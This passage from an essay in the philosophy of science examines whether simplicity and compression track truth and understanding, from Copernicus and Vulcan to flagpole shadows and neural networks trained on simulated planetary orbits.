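Textbooks often present Copernicus's astronomy as a victory for simplicity. Galileo defended it partly by arguing that nature does not multiply things unnecessarily. In Ptolemy's system, each planet moves on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves along a larger circle around the Earth. For each of the five planets then known, one of these two motions takes exactly a year. Ptolemy had no explanation for this. Copernicus replaced the five yearly motions with one, the Earth's motion around the Sun.

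The two systems are much closer in other respects. Copernicus wanted every circle to turn at a uniform rate about its own centre, which Ptolemy had not required, so he had to add small circles of his own. In an early sketch, he said that 34 circles were enough for the whole system. The writer Arthur Koestler later counted 48 in Copernicus's finished book, against 40 in a fifteenth-century version of Ptolemy's system. Historians count the circles differently, but no count gives Copernicus dramatically fewer. The two systems also predicted the planets' positions about equally well.

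The five yearly motions don't make Ptolemy's system much longer. Stating five periods separately, each to one part in a million, takes about 100 bits, while stating one takes about 20. But an astronomer could state the year once and add that each planet has a motion with that period, which would save most of the difference.

The coincidence can still count as evidence. Ptolemy's scheme would work with almost any five periods, while Copernicus's requires all of them to be a year, so the observed match is much more probable if Copernicus was right. This argument does not depend on a preference for simple theories. However, it also supports Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles a motionless Earth. Both systems have the same distances and directions between the Sun, the Earth and the planets, and they take about equally long to describe.

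Physics eventually ruled out Tycho's system. Newton's laws do not allow a body as massive as the Sun to circle one as light as the Earth, and in the 1720s James Bradley found a yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars that the Earth's motion explains. The case therefore fits Sober's and Norton's views better than Swinburne's. The statistical defences of simplicity do not apply to it either, because, as Norton observes, the comparison between Copernicus and Ptolemy does not essentially depend on errors in the data.

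### Neptune and Vulcan

By 1845 Uranus was about two arcminutes, or roughly a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width, from where astronomers expected it to be based on Newton's law and the known planets. Some astronomers wondered whether gravity followed a different law so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris assumed instead that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the calculated position.

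In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The long axis of its orbit turns slowly, and the known planets could not account for all of this motion. The unexplained part is about 43 arcseconds per century by later measurements. Le Verrier proposed one or more bodies between Mercury and the Sun. An amateur astronomer said he had seen such a planet cross the Sun's face, and others searched for decades for this planet, which they called Vulcan, but it does not exist.

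A preference for few objects would have counted against both Neptune and Vulcan. A preference for short laws would have counted in favour of both, since they allowed astronomers to keep Newton's law unchanged. Only Neptune turned out to exist, so each preference would have given the right answer for one planet and the wrong answer for the other.

Total description length does somewhat better, because it includes the residuals. A new planet takes seven numbers to describe, one for its mass and six for its position and velocity, while a change in the exponent of Newton's law takes only one. But Uranus sped up until about 1822 and then slowed down, as it would if it were overtaking a planet farther out. A new exponent would produce a steady drift, so it would leave large residuals.

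Mercury's orbit drifts steadily. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that gravity would produce the drift if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. For a nearly circular orbit, the extra turning is π × 0.00000016 radians per revolution, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over Mercury's 415 revolutions per century. For Mercury alone, changing the exponent was a much shorter addition to the theory than adding a planet. But the same exponent would turn the Moon's orbit by about 140 arcseconds per century, and observations of the Moon ruled that out.

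Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the 43 arcseconds in 1915 without any number adjusted to fit Mercury. It was not obviously the simple option. Norton quotes the astronomer George Ellery Hale, who admitted in 1920 that the theory's complications were beyond him, and a 1973 textbook that calls the theory's geometric foundation the simplest of any physical theory. Between those dates, mathematicians and physicists had developed a mathematical language that suits general relativity.

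Sober and Norton can use background facts to explain part of the difference between Neptune and Vulcan. A faint planet beyond Uranus could easily have escaped notice, as Uranus itself had until 1781. A planet large enough to disturb Mercury should have been visible during eclipses or when it crossed the Sun, so Vulcan became less and less credible as searches failed. In 1859, however, one of the most relevant facts was the discovery of Neptune, which wrongly suggested that an unseen planet was disturbing Mercury too.

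Kelly's advice fits the early stage of both cases better. When the evidence has ruled out the current theory but does not yet single out a simplest successor, Kelly recommends suspending judgement, because choosing too early risks an unnecessary change of mind. Astronomers following this policy could search for Vulcan without believing that it existed. The search was worthwhile because repeated failures to see the planet would be strong evidence against its existence. Popper similarly valued simple theories because they are easier to refute.

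### Can past success justify the preference?

Using the success of science as evidence that simple theories tend to be true already assumes that simplicity is evidence of truth. The argument is that scientists have preferred simple theories for centuries and science has been very successful, so simplicity is probably a sign of truth. But these past cases fit both the hypothesis that simple theories tend to be true and the hypothesis that they tended to be true until today and will tend to be false from now on. We dismiss the second hypothesis as needlessly complicated, and anyone who doubts that simplicity is evidence has no reason to accept that step.

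An appeal to evolution has the same weakness. Natural selection may have given us a sense of simplicity that worked for finding food and avoiding predators. Kelly notes that it is unclear why this sense should help with scientific questions nobody has faced before, unless we assume that a guide reliable in familiar cases is reliable everywhere, which is again the simpler assumption.

Defenders can reply that the argument from simplicity's track record is only mildly circular. It relies on the preference for simplicity but doesn't include its conclusion among its premises. If simple theories had nearly always failed, even someone who trusted simplicity would have had to conclude that it was a poor guide. The record therefore gives people who already trust simplicity some further reason to do so, though it cannot persuade people who don't.

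The historical record also favours simplicity less than the argument assumes. Norton points out that alchemists tried to explain chemistry with three or four elements, while chemists now need more than ninety. Kelly and Genin (2014), in *Complexity, Ockham's Razor, and Truth*, mention the assumption that the laws of particle physics are the same for mirror images. The discovery that this is false led to a Nobel Prize in 1957. Darwin and Wallace used gradual migration and natural selection to explain where species live. Their theory assumed less than those of rivals who believed in vanished land bridges or moving continents. Some of those rivals were right that continents move, though most of the land bridges never existed.

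Simplicity's successes are also hard to count, because the winning theory usually has other advantages. Many people cite Einstein's special theory of relativity as a triumph of Ockham's razor because it did without the ether, the supposed medium for light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the rival theory also needed several ad hoc corrections and relied on an ether that nobody could detect even in principle. We can therefore learn little from this case about what positing fewer entities achieves by itself.

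Appeals to past cases are easier to defend when they are narrower. Biologists can check how often a trait such as wings has evolved independently, then decide how much weight to give a family tree that requires fewer changes. Like anyone generalizing from a sample, they must assume that unexamined species resemble the examined ones, but they need not assume that nature as a whole is simple.

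## Is compressing observations the same as explaining them?

Chaitin's slogan that comprehension is compression implies that anyone who shortens a record of observations understands them better. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) question this by comparing two ways to shorten Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions. Kepler condensed about two decades of observations into three laws. A stenographer could instead copy the tables in shorthand, abbreviating the terms that recur, and fit them into a much shorter book. Only Kepler's laws would improve anyone's understanding of the planets.

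### From Brahe to Newton

Compressing observations a great deal does not guarantee understanding them. A longitude such as "12 degrees 34 minutes" has 21 characters, or 168 bits at eight bits each. Replacing "degrees" and "minutes" with single symbols leaves nine characters, so a stenographer can shorten a table of longitudes by more than half without learning anything about the sky. A defender of Chaitin's slogan can answer that this only removes waste from the notation. A circle contains 21,600 arcminutes, so an efficient code needs about 14.4 bits per longitude. Shorthand cannot shorten a table already written in that code, but Kepler's laws can, because they predict most of those bits.

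This answer deals with the stenographer, but it relies on a distinction between patterns in the notation and patterns in the planets' motion, which cannot be drawn by counting bits. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because people can shorten the same data using very different patterns in them. They distinguish the patterns by what each helps someone predict. The shorthand would work for other texts in the same notation, but nobody could use it to predict where Venus will be next month.

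They describe the progress from Brahe to Kepler to Newton as a gain in both understanding and compression. Brahe's tables list positions but contain no rule for finding new ones. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that the time T a planet takes to complete its orbit depends on half the orbit's longest diameter, a:

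T² = k a³.

An astronomer could now store a planet's path as a few numbers, but Kepler could not explain why the planets obeyed these laws. Newton derived them from his laws of motion and gravitation, which also give the value of k. To a very good approximation,

k = 4π² / GM,

where M is the mass of the central body and G is the same everywhere. Kepler's law needs one measured value of k for the Sun's planets and another for Jupiter's moons. In Newton's theory each value follows from a mass, and the same mass determines how much the path of a passing comet bends.

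Newton's theory would compress Brahe's tables little or no further than Kepler's ellipses do, because the ellipses already fit them about as well as Brahe could measure. Newton's theory gives a shorter total description than Kepler's when the data also include moons, comets, tides and falling bodies. Yet Newton's derivation of Kepler's laws explains them even to someone who cares only about planets.

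Some short statements describe a pattern without explaining it. For example, all the planets orbit the Sun in the same direction. Saying so once saves one bit for every planet after the first, but Newton's laws would also allow some to orbit the other way. As Chibbaro and Vulpiani recall, Newton concluded that the shared direction could not be a coincidence and must come from the initial conditions. Astronomers now explain it by saying that the planets formed from a single rotating disc of gas and dust.

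### Explanation as unification

Philosophers had a theory of explanation close to the compression view long before they discussed theories in terms of bits. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked why we understand the boiling of water better once we know that heat gives its molecules enough energy to overcome the forces between them. He denied that explaining something just means showing that it was to be expected. Doctors can predict measles from spots inside the mouth, but the spots do not explain why the illness develops. He also denied that explanations work by relating the unfamiliar to the familiar. Most people are familiar with refrigerators without understanding them, and physicists explain the familiar reflection of light by the less familiar behaviour of electromagnetic waves.

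Friedman proposed that explanations help us understand the world by unifying it. In his theory, as Roche and Sober summarise it in *Explanation = unification?*, a law explains other laws if it reduces the number we have to accept independently. Newton's theory does this for Kepler's laws, Galileo's law of falling bodies and the tides.

The word "independently" rules out merely joining unrelated laws. Connecting Kepler's laws to a law about gases with "and" would produce one statement that implies both but explains neither. The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected in 1976 that Friedman's definition excludes too much. Newton's explanation of the tides combines the law of gravitation with the laws of motion, and because people could accept these laws separately, Friedman's definition implies that the combination explains nothing. Roche and Sober argue that changing one element of the definition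 avoids this objection, though they also raise a new criticism of the theory. Counting bits handles both cases without special conditions, because joining two unrelated laws saves no bits, while two laws that jointly predict the tides can save far more bits than it takes to state them.

In 1981 Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead of laws. One Newtonian pattern is to list the forces on a body, set their sum equal to its mass times its acceleration, and solve for its path. On his account, the best explanations derive the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. Kitcher added that the patterns must be strict, because otherwise a single one could explain everything. For example, one could argue that God wants something to happen, that whatever God wants happens, and that it therefore happens. This theory also fails to compress the data in a two-part description. The theory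 is very short, but the residuals would have to list everything God wanted, so they would be as long as the original data.

Daniel Wilkenfeld made the link between understanding and compression explicit in 2018. As Queloz and Beckmann summarise his account, people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they have a representation and a process that together generate useful information about it from a shorter description. A doctor who knows only that the mouth spots precede measles therefore understands a little, and one who knows about the virus understands much more, because that knowledge also yields information about infection and vaccines. This ranking is sensible, but it depends largely on the word "useful", without which the stenographer's shorthand would count as better understanding of the planets.

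Paul Humphreys raised a different problem in 1993, originally against unification: a more unified system can be much harder to understand. His example was Jean Nicod's system of logic. Logicians normally use several symbols, including ones for "and", "or", "not" and "if and only if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that a single symbol, ↑, meaning "not both", can replace them all, and in 1917 Nicod reduced the axioms of this logic to one. In Nicod's system, "A or B" grows from three symbols to seven, ignoring brackets, and "A if and only if B" can grow from three to 23.

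Queloz and Beckmann call this a false economy, since a shorter theory makes each piece of reasoning longer. But a logician could define "or" and the other symbols once and then use them as usual, so the total length need not grow much. The real difficulty is that proofs from Nicod's axiom take many steps. Description length does not include the work of using a theory, which affects how well people understand it.

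### The flagpole and its shadow

According to Bangu (2016), in *Scientific explanation and understanding*, most philosophers now think that causal theories of explanation have defeated unification, a consensus that Bangu tries to overturn. A well-known argument on the causal side, which goes back to Sylvain Bromberger in the 1960s, concerns a flagpole. If the Sun is at an angle α above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length

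s = h / tan α.

When the Sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a shadow about 11.9 metres long. We can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height as easily as the height from the shadow's length, but only the first calculation explains its result.

Kitcher answered that we already explain the heights of objects by describing how people designed and built them. This pattern of explanation also covers objects that cast no shadow, so a second pattern that derives heights from shadows would add nothing. His answer works for flagpoles but not for planets. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to calculate the planets' positions in 1900 from those in 2000, or the other way round. Both calculations use the same pattern and yield the same number of conclusions, yet we normally think only the earlier positions explain the later ones.

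The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* classes Bas van Fraassen's theory as pragmatic. He denied that explanation always runs in the same direction. In his story, a man built a tower just high enough for its shadow to fall on a particular spot, so the shadow does seem to explain the height. The usual reply is that the man wanted the shadow before he built the tower, and that this wish explains the tower's height.

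Description length is also the same in both directions. Suppose someone measures 100 flagpoles and their shadows at one moment, using ten bits for each length. The full list takes 2,000 bits. Storing only the heights and calculating the shadows shrinks it to 1,000 bits plus a short formula, and so does storing only the shadows and calculating the heights. This illustrates a general theorem that describing x, and then y with the help of x, takes about as many bits as describing y, and then x with the help of y.

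The two directions give different predictions when people interfere. The next day, with the Sun at the same angle, someone saws the tops off ten poles and someone else lengthens the shadows of ten others by holding up boards. The new record lists the lengths they changed directly and their new values. A reader who thinks that heights determine shadows can work out everything else, because the shortened poles cast shorter shadows and the poles with lengthened shadows stay the same height. A reader who thinks that shadows determine heights gets all 20 of the other lengths wrong and needs 200 bits of corrections. The shortest way to avoid these corrections is to state that heights determine shadows.

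So a compression can capture the causal direction between a flagpole's height and its shadow, but only if the data distinguish lengths that people changed from lengths they merely observed, which is already a causal distinction. In 2010, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf proposed that, for data without interventions, we assume that a cause and the process that turns it into its effect contain no information about each other. The description that starts with the cause is then often shorter. This doesn't help with the flagpoles, because the heights and shadows are proportional and the two descriptions are equally long. Davies's demand that a compression should express causal links is therefore a further requirement, which the shortest description of the observations may not meet.

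### Why human theories are so short

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding produces compression but is not identical to it. They take understanding something to mean having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. A person with such a model doesn't need to store what they can predict from it, so Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. This view avoids the stenographer problem, because the stenographer's model concerns the notation. It avoids the flagpole problem only if the model includes the direction of causes, because the saving in bits cannot solve that problem alone.

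They also try to explain why people value very short theories. In their formula, a good model minimises

L(D|M) + λ L(M),

where λ measures how much a person cares about the length of the theory itself. Suppose one theory takes 100 bits and leaves 1,000 bits of residuals, while another takes 300 bits and leaves 750. With λ = 1, the second has the lower score, 1,050 against 1,100. With λ = 2, the first does, 1,200 against 1,350. The limits of human memory are one reason to give λ a high value. Queloz and Beckmann add two social reasons. We need to know whom to trust and whom to learn from, and it would take too long to watch everyone at work, so we ask people to explain what they know. Experts therefore benefit from having principles that they can state quickly, and teachers from having principles that fit into a lesson.

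One objection is that a chess grandmaster judging a position, or a wise person judging a moral problem, understands much that they cannot put into words. Queloz and Beckmann reply that these people also have compressed models, since they can deal with new cases without storing every past one. They say the social pressures push understanding towards short principles, but it does not always reach them. This is plausible, though their argument rests on what the concept of understanding is useful for. Even a scientist who never taught anyone would want theories small enough to work with.

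Born's joke about economising on thought is a useful reminder that people may accept a longer theory if it answers more of their questions. Chibbaro and Vulpiani go further and object that treating science as economy of thought would remove all objectivity from its laws. That does not follow from Queloz and Beckmann's account, because the needs of teachers may influence which of several accurate theories people prefer, but not whether a theory correctly predicts the position of Venus.

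Queloz and Beckmann expect that without the need to explain and teach, understanding would be what they call opaque, meaning that a model predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to state. They think many neural networks are like this.

### Networks that compress and networks that explain

Because codes correspond to probabilities, any program that predicts the next symbol can compress a file, and any compressor can make predictions. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested this by using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, black-and-white image patches and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla reduced the text to 8.3% of its size. In the detailed results, it reduced the images to 48.0% and the speech to 21.0% (the abstract gives 43.4% and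 16.4%). PNG, which is designed for images, reduced the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, which is designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30.3%.

These figures leave out the model itself, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. With the model included, the full description is about 140 times as long as the data. If the savings continued at the same rate, Chinchilla would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of text to overtake LZMA2, an ordinary compressor that reduces the same text to 23.0% of its original size.

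Compressing images well did not require much understanding of what they show. When Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla to fill in the missing halves of photographs, the results looked less noisy than gzip's but still incoherent.

A more direct test uses planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, with 1,000 positions from each. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it further to predict the force elsewhere. If the network had relied on Newton's mechanics to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, its predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for formulas that matched them, five samples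 of solar systems gave five different laws, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

where m₁ is one of the two masses. This formula does not even contain the distance. A simpler method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

This is good evidence that a model can predict accurately, and so save many bits, without having found the law behind the data. It is weaker evidence against the view that understanding means having the shortest description, because the network's compression of the orbits was very far from optimal. At 16 bits per parameter, the network takes about 1.7 billion bits. That is less than 1% of the roughly 255 billion bits in the training data, but a program that applies Newton's law might take a few thousand.

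The further training may also have damaged what the network had learned. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and looked for a fixed weighted sum of its internal activity that matched the force. Across 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the sum's correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.05 for a network they had trained further in the way Vafa and colleagues did. A formula fitted to the weighted sum contained the correct 1/r² term and an incorrect extra term. They traced the damage partly to the new training examples, which all had a star of the same mass. The further training weakened the network's information about speed and distance.

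The result shows that the network contained information about the force, but not that it used Newton's law. A planet's acceleration follows from three successive positions, so any network that predicts the next position accurately has nearly all it needs to calculate the force, even if it predicts by fitting an ellipse. Vafa and colleagues had already noted that such tests cannot show which of the available quantities a network relies on.

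Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, compared the two methods directly. They trained networks on simulated orbits and varied how many past positions each network could see. With 100 positions, its internal activity matched the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions the result was reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step Δt,

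next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

and the acceleration depends only on the current position if the star's mass is known. All the orbits had the same central mass. In data like those of Vafa and colleagues, where the mass varied, two positions would not have been enough.

The Keplerian network predicted better over long periods than the network whose activity resembled the deeper theory, Newton's, because an ellipse fitted to 100 positions is less sensitive to errors than a force calculated from two. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike any in its training data, but this is speculation. They chose to give it two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Hosni and Vulpiani argue that compression leaves out a part of understanding, the choice of relevant variables, and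 here the researchers made that choice for the network.

Language models can now state laws as well as make predictions. In a small test from 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lists of planetary positions with ten values of the force, without saying what the values measured, and most of the models' predictions for the remaining positions were poor. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) lets models run experiments in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had 16 rounds of experiments in a flat world where gravity weakens in proportion to distance instead of its square. It wrote down the correct law and explained that gravity takes this form in two dimensions. Physics textbooks contain that explanation, so Claude may have recognised the law instead of working it out from the data. Even so, its answer meets Queloz and Beckmann's social requirements,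 because other people can check it, learn it and use it.
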